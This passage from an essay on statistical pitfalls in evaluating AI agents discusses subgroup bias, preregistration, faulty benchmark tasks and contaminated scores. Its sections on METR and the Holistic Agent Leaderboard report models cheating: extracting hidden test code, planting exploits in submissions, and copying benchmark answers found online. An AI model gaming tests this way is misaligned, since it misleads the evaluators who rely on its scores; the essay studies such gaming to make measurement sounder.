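Researchers can deal with both problems by comparing repeated runs of one model on one task. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) does this to study which tools agents use. After adjustment for run length, the overlap between the tools used and a standard set for the task was 0.053 higher in successful runs than in failed ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither the model nor the difficulty of the task can explain this difference. However, an agent may call unusual tools because its run is already going wrong, so the comparison does not prove that choosing unusual tools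 causes failure.

### Which groupings are safe?

The safest groups are those fixed before the agent acts. Groups that depend on the agent's conduct, or on how others reacted to it, can create differences unrelated to the research question.

| Fixed before the run | Affected by the run |
|---|---|
| Task type | Number of steps or tool calls |
| Difficulty as rated in advance | Cost or time used |
| Model and harness version | Number of commits and size of the change |
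| Repository and its earlier activity | Review comments and requests for changes |
| A random fault in the first tool call | Any fault during the run |

The last row comes from the calculator experiment, where Adeniji and colleagues estimated the harm done by faults in two ways. For nemotron-3-ultra, accuracy differed by about 26 points between runs with at least one fault and runs with none. The difference was only 8.4 points when they compared runs by whether the first calculator call was faulty.

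The first comparison is biased because each call has a 15% chance of a fault, so runs with more calls are more likely to have at least one. That probability is 1 − 0.85ⁿ for *n* calls, which is 39% for 3 calls and 96% for 20. Because nemotron-3-ultra's loops involve many calls, most of its struggling runs were in the group with faults.

This can produce a large difference even if faults do no harm. Suppose 800 runs make 3 calls each and succeed 95% of the time, while 200 runs get stuck, make 40 calls each and succeed 40% of the time. About 309 of the short runs and almost all of the long ones will have a fault. The success rate will be 73% among runs with a fault and 95% among those without. This 22-point difference comes entirely from the number of calls.

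Comparing runs by whether the first call had a fault avoids this problem, because the harness assigns that fault at random before the run can go well or badly. But runs in both groups can have later faults, so the 8.4-point difference measures the effect of one early fault, not of an unreliable calculator in general. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 16.0 points.

In some cases of Simpson's paradox, the total is therefore a better guide than the separate groups. The table of agents A and B could instead have columns for "short run" and "long run", with both agents attempting the same 1,000 tasks. In this version, A gets lost so often that 900 of its runs become long. It still has the higher success rate in both columns, but only because its long runs include many tasks that B finished quickly. B is better at this set of tasks, since it solved 795 of them and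 A solved 450. The numbers are the same as in the original table, so choosing the right comparison requires knowing how the groups arose.

The commit counts in the co-authorship study raise the same problem. A person who works on a pull request may add commits to it, and this may be part of how human involvement helps. If so, comparing only pull requests with several commits removes some of the effect the study set out to measure. This restriction is still useful because it excludes many abandoned drafts, but the smaller difference that remains isn't necessarily a more accurate estimate of that effect.

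In their follow-up, Yu and colleagues separated variables known when an agent opens a pull request from those that can change later. They trained models to predict which pull requests would be merged and measured how often a model ranked a merged pull request above an unmerged one. The models did so 83% of the time with all variables and 74% of the time with only the agent, the task type and the repository's earlier activity. Part of the models' apparent ability to predict acceptance therefore came from variables that can reflect the review itself.

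Groups that are defined independently of the results can still be a poor guide to how hard tasks are for agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 coding tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, even though the tasks needed only small changes to a single file and human annotators had expected them to take less than an hour. Grouping tasks by how many agents solved them would capture difficulty better, but the groups would then depend on the results, and a different set of agents would produce different groups.

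### The costs of splitting results

Smaller groups give less precise results. If an agent succeeds in half of 1,000 independent runs, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If those runs are split into ten groups of 100, the margin is about 10 points for each group's success rate and about 14 points for the difference between two groups. These margins are wider if the runs are clustered.

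Pinna and colleagues report that Claude Code had the highest acceptance rate for documentation, at 92.3%, and warn that the sample is small. Their percentages imply 12 acceptances out of 13, which gives a 95% interval from about 67% to 99%. In the full dataset, Claude Code's rate was 75% for 32 pull requests, well below Codex's 92%.

A group with no successes can be especially misleading. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) groups runs through mazes by the length of the shortest solution, which is fixed in advance. Agents succeeded in 5 of 39 runs through mazes that needed 30 actions or fewer, and in none of 15 runs through mazes that needed 46 to 60. But even if the runs were independent, 0 successes in 15 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20%, so these two groups alone don't show that the longer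 mazes were harder. The study also measures how far agents got, and the average fell from 0.287 for the shortest mazes to 0.070 for the longest. A graded measure like this can reveal differences that a count of successes would miss.

A result that is statistically significant in one group but not in another doesn't by itself show that the groups differ. A faulty first call reduced Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by 6.6 points (interval 0.8 to 13.1) and Gemma-4-31B's by 5.2 points (interval −0.1 to 11.0). Only the first interval excludes zero, but the estimates are almost the same. A study that claims a difference between groups has to test the difference itself and rule out that its instrument makes more errors in one group than in the other.

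When a study makes many comparisons, some are likely to be significant by chance. Pinna and colleagues made 64 comparisons between pairs of agents on particular task types. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would be significant even if no agents differed, and the chance of at least one would be 96% if the tests were independent. The researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and 6 of the 64 comparisons remained significant. This correction also misses more real differences, especially in small groups.

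### Preregistering experiments with AI agents

A correction for multiple comparisons only works if researchers count every comparison they tried. If they can choose groups after seeing the results, they can report only the groups that support their conclusion. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes that researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting any data.

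The practice is common in medicine and increasingly common in psychology. A large psychology project published in 2015 repeated earlier studies, and only 36% of the repeats found significant results, compared with 97% of the originals. Vaccaro argues that experiments with AI agents are even more vulnerable, because researchers can try another model or prompt in seconds for very little money.

Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand, in a simulation covering 2,430 combinations of model family, prompt, question, anchor and treatment of outliers. Results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction. A researcher could therefore pick three models that happened to agree and present their agreement as proof that the finding was robust.

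The simulation shows how much selective reporting could distort a result, but not how often researchers do it. Some of the variation may also be real. If model families differ in how susceptible they are to anchoring, a breakdown by model is itself a finding, as long as the researchers report all the models they tested.

Under the proposed template, researchers report the exact model versions, prompts, settings and retry limits, and their rules for excluding refusals and malformed answers. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilots, and which analyses test a hypothesis rather than explore the data. If they want to show that a result holds across models, they list all the models in advance and report the results for every one. Researchers could also register in advance how they will define groups, which group comparisons matter most and how small a group can be before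 they merge it with another.

The economists Horton, Filippas and Manning doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies, correctly, that low costs make it easier to search for a desired result. They also make it easier to run the whole experiment before registering it. In the template, researchers confirm that they haven't started collecting data, but nobody can easily check this, and Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie.

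Publishing the code is not a substitute for preregistration, even if others can cheaply repeat the experiment, because the code shows only the final version and not the attempts that came before it. Vaccaro argues that preregistration would not stifle unexpected discoveries, since researchers can still report them as exploratory. Plans can also include decisions that depend on early results, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

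The template fits new experiments better than studies of existing logs, because researchers analysing AIDev can't say that data collection hasn't begun. They could instead choose their groups using some of the repositories and test them on the rest. They can also check their results against new data. Between the two co-authorship studies, the differences for Copilot and Devin remained large, but Cursor's changed from +3.7 points to −10.6. The follow-up is only a partial test because it used an expanded version of the same dataset.

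### When the total is the right answer

A total is the right figure for describing what happened. Agent A failed 550 of its 1,000 tasks, and a company that has to fix those failures by hand needs to know that number, however hard the tasks were. If the company relied on the standardised success rate of 65%, it would expect only 350 failures.

Totals are also a fair way to compare agents that attempted the same tasks, as almost all of the 19 agents studied by Mehtiyev and Assunção did. When the mix of tasks is the same, an agent that does better than another in every task group also has the better total. But the ranking applies only to that mix, so someone who mainly needs help with documentation should look at the results for documentation.

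## What makes a metric contaminated, and how much can it distort?

A metric is contaminated if its values depend systematically on something other than the behaviour it is named for. A "problem-solving rate" partly measures copying if it includes runs in which the agent copied the answer, and it partly measures the grader's errors if the grader rejects correct solutions. This can happen even when the log is accurate and the scoring program follows its rule exactly. On Moltbook, posts that owners dictated contaminate any measure of what agents choose to write.

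Random error is different because it averages out over many runs, while contamination stays:

observed score = true score + contamination + random error

When researchers compare two agents and run enough tests to make the random error negligible, they get

observed difference = true difference + (contamination of A − contamination of B)

Suppose agent A can solve 60% of a set of tasks without shortcuts, and agent B can solve 55%. If shortcuts add 10 points to both scores, the agents get 70% and 65%, and the difference is still correct. If shortcuts add 2 points to A's score and 10 to B's, the agents get 62% and 65%, and B wrongly appears better. With 500 independent runs per agent, the margin of error on that 3-point difference would be about 6 points, so careful readers would draw no conclusion. With 10,000 runs per agent, the margin would be about 1.3 points, and readers would be more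 confident in the wrong ranking.

Many AI researchers use "contamination" in a narrower sense, for test questions or answers that leaked into a model's training data. That is one cause among several:

| Cause | Usual effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts counted as success | Too high | The agent extracts the hidden tests |
| Faulty tasks or graders | Too low or too high | The tests require a function name that the task never mentions |
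| A test set-up that holds agents back | Too low | A tool for upgrading seats changes only the price |
| Answers found during the run | Too high | The agent finds the benchmark's answers online |
| Answers leaked into training data | Too high | The model remembers the original solution |

### How cheating changed a time horizon from 11 to 270 hours

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR gives a model over a hundred software tasks, runs it six times on each, and fits a curve relating the probability of success to task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

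In June, METR (2026) reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

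| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The estimates differ so much partly because the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so a horizon of 270 hours is an extrapolation far beyond the longest task. A simple version of the curve is

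probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve. Suppose *b* is 0.6. A model that succeeds on 55% of eight-hour tasks then has a horizon of 11 hours. With a success rate of 70% on those tasks the horizon is 33 hours, and with 85% it is 144 hours. Reclassifying a modest number of runs on long tasks can therefore multiply the horizon.

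Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Dropping runs that crashed on hard tasks creates the same problem. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible cheating, and several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs. A cheating run that these checks miss still counts as a success, so even the 11.3-hour figure could be too high. It could also be too low, because the model might have solved some tasks legitimately if it hadn't cheated. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness, but it believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks also influence cheating.

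Readers also depend on METR's account of these runs. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Whether an exploit contaminates a metric depends on what the metric claims to measure. To the objection that a working shortcut is also a capability, Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a flaw in the test may not survive a small change in the environment. This is right if the metric claims to measure software engineering, but exploits are the behaviour of interest for somebody who wants to know whether an agent can break out of its restrictions.

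An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, had a similar but smaller gap. METR estimated its time horizon at about 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours when it counted as success, according to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*. The two figures come from scoring the same runs in different ways, not from a later correction. The source is weak because it is a news article labelled as AI-generated and it wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own.

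### Which tasks did OpenAI audit in SWE-bench Verified?

Faulty tests can affect a score even if no agent cheats. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives a description of a software problem and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the agent's solution is correct. In 2024, software engineers screened the benchmark's 500 tasks for faults.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, the ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is 82 tasks:

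- *Tests that are too strict (49 tasks):* They reject correct solutions that differ from the original in some detail. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a solution that uses another name fails.
- *Tests that check too much (26 tasks):* They require features outside the description. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.
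- *Other faults (7 tasks).*

The audit found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it examined (59.4%). Those 82 are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but some of the 362 unaudited tasks may be faulty too. In particular, the audit was likely to miss tasks with tests so lax that wrong solutions pass. Models will seem to solve these tasks consistently, so they are unlikely to be among the 138.

OpenAI also found that answers had leaked into training data, which raises scores instead of lowering them. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared in a later version of the software.

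To look for more leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task, with up to 15 turns to extract details. Another model judged how much each answer revealed, and people checked the strongest examples. All three models could reproduce an original fix or the exact wording of a problem description for at least some tasks. These results show that leaks exist, but they don't measure how many points leaks add to a score.

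Either problem could matter a great deal. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 30 tasks. That is about as many as the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, and far fewer than the 82 faulty ones. OpenAI concludes that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful progress in software development. The evidence justifies distrusting the 6-point gain, but it doesn't show that models failed to improve.

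### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks. It later audited that benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it withdrew the recommendation.

This audit started with all 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Only those 286 received two closer reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task.

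| | Tasks judged broken | Share of the 731 tasks | Main fault: tests too lax |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% | 4.1% |
| Engineers | 249 | 34.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so they don't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. The reviews also weren't fully independent of the filter. The engineers first formed their own view of each task but could then read the filter's analysis, and they knew that every task they reviewed was already under suspicion.

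Judging by the published scores, models probably pass some broken tasks. OpenAI reports that pass rates rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks if 200 are broken, or 105 if 249 are. Lax tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, account for at most about 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. That leaves at least 26 to 36 passes on tasks whose main fault was something else, such as an unstated requirement. On those tasks, the model may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the original fix from training, or found the fix during the run.

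### A customer-service test that held agents back

τ-bench Airline has 50 tasks in which an agent helps an airline customer. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy while it looks up and changes bookings. The usual metric is pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of five independent attempts at a task.

Kirgis and colleagues suspected that agents failed some tasks through no fault of their own. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, or that better agents failed more often, and used these patterns to write the rubric for their two model judges. The 25 tasks that the researchers themselves judged faulty fall into three groups:

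- In nine, the answer key contradicts the policy, for example by expecting the agent to cancel a booking that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel.
- In eight, the instructions are ambiguous or lead the simulated customer astray. One customer books a new flight when it should be doing something else.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the grader is wrong. The tool for upgrading a cabin changes the price but not the cabin.

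When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They did not repair and rerun those tasks, so 40.0% is the average on the remaining 25. The two averages imply that the models' average pass^5 on the faulty tasks was only 1.6%.

Occasional faults have a large effect on this metric. If the simulated customer goes off course in 30% of runs, an agent that makes no mistakes will have a pass^5 of 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% on that task.

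The doubling alone doesn't prove that the tasks were faulty, because removing any 25 tasks that agents almost never pass would nearly double the average, even if the tasks were just very hard. The main evidence is the description of each fault. The Amazon team's separate check partly supports the finding, since it flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the same 25. Counting only the tasks that both teams flagged gives 20 faulty tasks, and counting those that either team flagged gives 29.

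It is also unclear how agents would score on the faulty tasks after repair. If they failed all of them, their average over the 50 tasks would be 20%. If they did as well as on the other tasks, it would be 40%. Kirgis and colleagues' conclusion that the benchmark understated the models' capability by nearly half assumes something close to the second case.

Faulty graders have lowered scores on other benchmarks too. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance caused by a scoring bug in HCAST, a collection of tasks that METR uses for its time horizons. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, overly strict numerical limits led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

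### Agents that looked up the answers

An agent with internet access can sometimes find the answers to its test. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on several benchmarks through a common harness, found this by inspecting logs. Kirgis and colleagues describe web agents that should have answered questions through research but instead found the benchmark's dataset on a public website, noted in their reasoning that it was a benchmark for testing AI systems, and copied the answers. In another test, an agent had to run code to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper, but read the result from a text file instead.

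The final answers alone would not have revealed either case. These two cases do not show how often agents cheat in this way. Several researchers worked on both the leaderboard and the paper by Kirgis and colleagues, so the paper's account isn't an independent check. However, CAISI separately observed the same kind of behaviour in cybersecurity agents that found published solutions online.

A count of lookups would still not show how much they inflate a score. Kirgis and colleagues advise researchers to first calculate how common a behaviour is in successful runs and in failed runs. If nearly all lookups occur in runs that fail anyway, they hardly affect the success rate.

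The best way to measure how much contamination distorts a score is to block access to the answers and run the test again. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did this with SWE-Bench Pro, according to another company's blog (Hyrax, 2026). Cursor built an agent to audit the logs and found that in 63% of its successful runs, Claude Opus 4.8 at its Max setting had retrieved the fix from the web or from the project's stored history. When Cursor closed off that history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

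If the 63% applies to the same runs as the 87.1%, these figures allow a comparison with the scoring rules that METR used:

| Treatment of runs that retrieved the fix | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | Published score | 87.1% |
| Count as failures | 87.1 × 0.37 | 32.2% |
| Drop | 32.2 / (32.2 + 12.9) | 71.4% |
| Close off access and run again | Published score | 73.0% |

Counting every retrieved fix as a failure would have understated the model's ability by about 41 points, because it could solve most of those problems without copying. Dropping those runs gives almost the right answer here, but that may be a coincidence. This method would not work if agents mostly looked up the hardest problems.

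The 73.0% has its own weaknesses. Programmers often consult documentation online, so restricting internet access may also have removed legitimate help, and the restriction can't remove fixes that the model remembers from training. The 63% depends on Cursor's auditing agent, and Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn that such tools are fallible.

Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after also finding that some models copied fixes from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

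### From a contaminated score to a ranking and a trend

Contamination in a score often affects rankings and forecasts too, because other people reuse the score without its qualifications. METR's time horizon is an example. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely researchers, businesspeople and journalists share the chart, and notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

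The treatment of cheating can change the ranking of models on this chart. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours. GPT-5.4 is well behind it under METR's standard rule, at 5.7 hours, but slightly ahead if cheating counts as success, at 13 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule. If cheating counted as success, it would be far ahead of both. The order is uncertain even under the standard rule, because the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 5 to 40 hours, well to either side of 12.

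The effect on a trend can be just as large. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026 and published its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol 126 days later. Somebody who drew a line through these two models would conclude the following:

| Horizon used for GPT-5.6 Sol | Doublings since Claude Opus 4.6 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | Slightly below zero | No growth |
| 71 hours | 2.6 | 49 days |
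| 270 hours | 4.5 | 28 days |

A serious forecast would use many more models, so each one would have less effect. But the newest models lie at the end of the line, where a single point affects the slope most.

Contamination that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor would not change the doubling time, because growth depends on the ratios between horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found something similar for errors in the estimates of how long people need for each task. Plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A bias that grows with the length of the task might be an exception. For example, the doubling time could change if METR hired stronger programmers to time the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did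 not have the data to test this.

Cheating doesn't seem to affect all models equally. Counting it as success multiplies the horizon of GPT-5.4 by 2.3 and that of GPT-5.6 Sol by at least 23. If newer models cheat more, and evaluators miss a constant share of the cheating, the measured trend will be too steep even under the standard rule.

An uncontaminated metric can also support a bad forecast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. His main explanation is that real work is messier than test tasks. This problem would exist even if no model had ever cheated, and it requires a different remedy, such as testing agents on real work.

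Reproducing a score does not remove contamination either. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* charts progress on the benchmark and checks its set-up by reproducing the published results for GPT-5.4. Such a check can reveal mistakes in the set-up, but both sets of results come from the same tasks, including the broken ones.

### When is a contaminated metric still useful?

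A contaminated metric can still put limits on the true value if researchers know the direction of the contamination or the number of cases it could affect. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, pass rates rose by 57.0 points in eight months, and the engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken. Even if models had failed every broken task at the start and passed every one at the end, the other tasks would still account for 22.9 points of the rise, so the broken tasks that OpenAI identified can't explain the whole improvement.

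Copied answers can affect sound tasks too, so they must be accounted for separately. With access to the answers blocked, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 73.0%, about 50 points above the 23.3% at the start of the period. Subtracting 34.1 points for broken tasks leaves a rise of at least 15.6 points. This figure assumes that the two tests used comparable set-ups, and it doesn't account for broken tasks that the filter missed or fixes that models remembered from training. Models probably improved at these tasks, but the benchmark can't show by how much.

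On SWE-bench Verified, the 82 faulty tasks could change a comparison between two models by up to 16.4 points, so the same calculation can't show whether the recent 6-point gain is real. Strict tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so the published score is neither an upper nor a lower limit on a model's true performance.

A contaminated metric can still rank agents correctly if the true difference between them is larger than the difference in their contamination. On τ-bench Airline, agents almost never succeeded five times in a row on the faulty tasks. If this was true of every agent, the faulty tasks roughly halved all scores and the gaps between them but didn't change the ranking. But some faults penalise better agents more. When the answer key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent that follows the policy fails and a careless one may pass, so with enough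 such tasks the worse agent would rank higher.

To rely on a ranking, researchers need evidence that the contamination is similar across the agents or too small to change their order. For cheating, this means estimating how often each agent cheats, how many cases the detector misses, and how often the agent would have succeeded without cheating. A low average rate across agents isn't enough, because one agent may account for most of the cheating.

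Other measurements can help if they don't share the same flaw. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models, even though its own estimates ranged from 11 to over 270 hours. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is weak evidence here, because METR needed to rule out that the model had broken it. The other benchmarks are better evidence, if the model did not cheat on them too.

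## How should a finding built on a contaminated metric be labelled?

METR found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating, so it published three figures and warned that none was robust. Researchers who discover a contaminated metric in their own work must likewise decide how to report every finding based on it. One option is to label the finding with a short notice describing the problem and how much of the finding still holds.

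### The case for a label

Most readers can't recompute the result. The logs may be private, and even if they are public, readers would first have to work out which runs are affected.

Findings also spread without their caveats. In a note METR (2026) published in January, one of its time-horizon paper's main authors, who believes that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, points out that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently. Smith's news article about GPT-5.4 describes it as if it were.

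The case for labelling also depends on the assumption that later corrections often fail to reach the people who cite the original. Retractions are the best-known evidence. In biomedicine, retracted papers continue to be cited, mostly without any mention of the retraction. The comparison with agent research is loose, since a retraction withdraws a whole paper and a contaminated metric may affect only one number in it. The evidence also counts partly against labels, because a retraction notice is itself a kind of label, and many citing authors evidently miss or ignore it.

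A correction may not even reach the rest of the same paper. Li reclassified the accounts on Moltbook but kept comparing them with a percentage from the old classification. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied agents that write notes to a memory and later read them. They corrected the final share of false notes in one experiment from 0.994 to the measured 0.993 in their abstract, but a table in the appendix still gives 0.994 for what appears to be the same experiment. The difference is trivial, but they missed it while systematically checking their paper for such errors.

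### Deletion, silent replacement and general limitations

Deleting the finding stops new readers from relying on it, but leaves people who have already cited it with no explanation of what was wrong. The finding may also still be partly useful. For example, the contaminated scores on SWE-Bench Pro still suggest that models improved.

Replacing the number without explanation leaves two values in circulation. If Li had not explained why the share of autonomous accounts differs between the two drafts, a reader who saw both figures could easily conclude that Moltbook had changed.

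The mildest alternative is a general limitation at the end of the paper. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested how data-analysis agents react when a tool returns a wrong result. They write in their limitations section that "historical delivery exceptions" and the related analyses "are documented separately". Only readers who read the appendix learn that a software fault put some of the wrong results in the wrong place. The limitations sentence is accurate, but it doesn't tell readers which numbers to distrust or by how much.

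### What a label contains

| Entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Affected metric | Other numbers in the study may be sound |
| Cause | Readers can check whether their own data have the same fault |
| Number of affected units, with the denominator | It limits how far the result could move |
| Direction of the error | A rate that is too low can still serve as a lower bound |
| Result without the affected units | Readers can see whether the finding depends on them |
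| Present status, with a date | People who cite the finding need a short answer |

Four statuses cover most cases. The examples come from findings discussed in earlier sections:

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stands | The conclusion holds under every reasonable way of counting the affected units | Agentless scores higher than SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified |
| Weakened | The conclusion holds, but the effect is smaller, less certain or limited to fewer cases | Calculator faults reduce nemotron-3-ultra's accuracy |
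| Undecided | Some reasonable treatments support the conclusion and others don't | GPT-5.6 Sol has a longer time horizon than Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Withdrawn | The researchers no longer make the claim | Developers should switch to SWE-Bench Pro |

OpenAI withdrew its advice about SWE-Bench Pro. The other three statuses are judgements based on the published figures, and the researchers did not use these terms.

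A finding is "undecided" rather than "weakened" if the effect could be zero or negative under a reasonable treatment of the data. Authors will be more tempted to avoid this label than any other. If a result disappears when they exclude the affected runs, they may call it "weakened" because the original estimate was in the expected direction.

### Results with and without the affected runs

Tao and Yin's agents answer questions about small tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. A program between the agent and its tools alters a result before the agent sees it, for example by attaching the right amount to the wrong store. The table stays intact, so the agent can discover the error by looking at the original rows. One of the main metrics is the blind compliance rate, the share of runs with an altered result in which the agent adopts the wrong answer without noticing a problem or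 checking.

One type of alteration was supposed to reverse the sign of the answer, but the program reversed the first number it found. Sometimes it changed only part of a number, and in 20 cases it changed nothing of substance, for example by turning 0 into −0. Tao and Yin audited 3,319 recorded alterations and flagged 204 of them (6.1%), which occurred in 157 runs. They kept the original logs and published the rates with and without the flagged alterations. For their main evaluation of a GPT model on 118 tasks, the results were:

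| Harness | Runs with an altered result | Blind compliance | Runs after exclusion | Blind compliance after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 101 | 37.6% | 99 | 38.4% |
| smolagents | 87 | 52.9% | 83 | 55.4% |
| AutoGen | 101 | 26.7% | 93 | 29.0% |

Judging by these percentages, the number of blindly compliant runs stayed the same in each row, at 38, 46 and 27. None of the 14 excluded runs was blindly compliant, which makes sense because the agent had not received the wrong answer it was supposed to adopt. Including them made the original rates slightly too low, but the order of the three harnesses doesn't change.

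Tao and Yin point out that excluding these runs from the calculation still can't show how the agent would have responded if the program had worked. In this evaluation, the program altered only one result per run, so after it changed the wrong number, every later result the agent saw was correct.

Worst-case bounds indicate the remaining uncertainty. If the program had worked in all eight excluded AutoGen runs, the blind compliance rate would have been between 26.7% (27/101) and 34.7% (35/101). The 29.0% in the table is correct only if the eight agents would have complied at about the same rate as the other 93. Tao and Yin also warn that their audit caught only faults a program can detect, so some unflagged alterations may also be wrong.

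A second check avoids part of the problem. In a comparison using another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, a second attempt at each task had raised the success rate under altered results by 11.0 percentage points. The check removed all eight tasks that used sign reversal, whether or not the fault occurred in a given run, and the gain on the remaining 110 tasks was 11.8 points (95% interval 6.4 to 18.2). This exclusion is safer because the type of alteration was fixed before the agent started, whereas the fault depended partly on what the agent asked its tools to return. But it leaves no evidence about how agents handle reversed signs.

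Only new runs can provide that evidence. Tao and Yin repaired the program and tried it on 16 tasks, including the eight with sign reversal. The agent solved all 16 on its first attempt despite the altered results, so a second attempt had nothing to improve. The finding that a second attempt helps still holds for the other types of error, but whether it helps with reversed signs remains unknown.

### One exclusion can affect two findings differently

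*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) reports a small test of Praxa, a harness that Creadore developed. The agent attempted each of 12 command-line tasks three times with extra planning, self-check and recovery steps, and three times without them. It passed 17 of 36 runs in each condition. In each condition, the three runs on one task had no readable test result, and Creadore counted them as failures.

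| | Without extra steps | With extra steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs passed, all runs | 17 of 36 | 17 of 36 | None |
| Runs passed, unreadable results excluded | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | None |
| Input tokens, all runs | 1.62 million | 2.23 million | +37% |
| Input tokens, unreadable results excluded | 0.90 million | 1.48 million | +64% |

Statuses should apply to findings, not to metrics or papers. In this experiment, the success rates are tied with or without the unreadable runs, but the extra steps' estimated use of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) is much higher without those runs. The excluded task used many tokens in both conditions, so including it made the difference look smaller. A single label on the whole experiment would be misleading, because the tie stands while the size of the increase in token use is uncertain.

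Creadore recommends that when two versions of a metric disagree, researchers withhold the metric or reconcile the versions instead of quoting whichever they prefer. For example, an early summary of the same experiment reported that the agent undid its work 3 times and ran 13 rounds of self-checks, but it included only one log per task. The totals over all 36 runs were 13 and 42. The extra steps were therefore more active than the summary suggested, which makes the lack of improvement more informative.

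Creadore could reconcile these figures because the individual logs still existed. If the logs had been lost, it would have been right to withhold the figures and put a notice in their place, since withholding them without explanation would in effect have deleted them.

### Papers that list their own withdrawn claims

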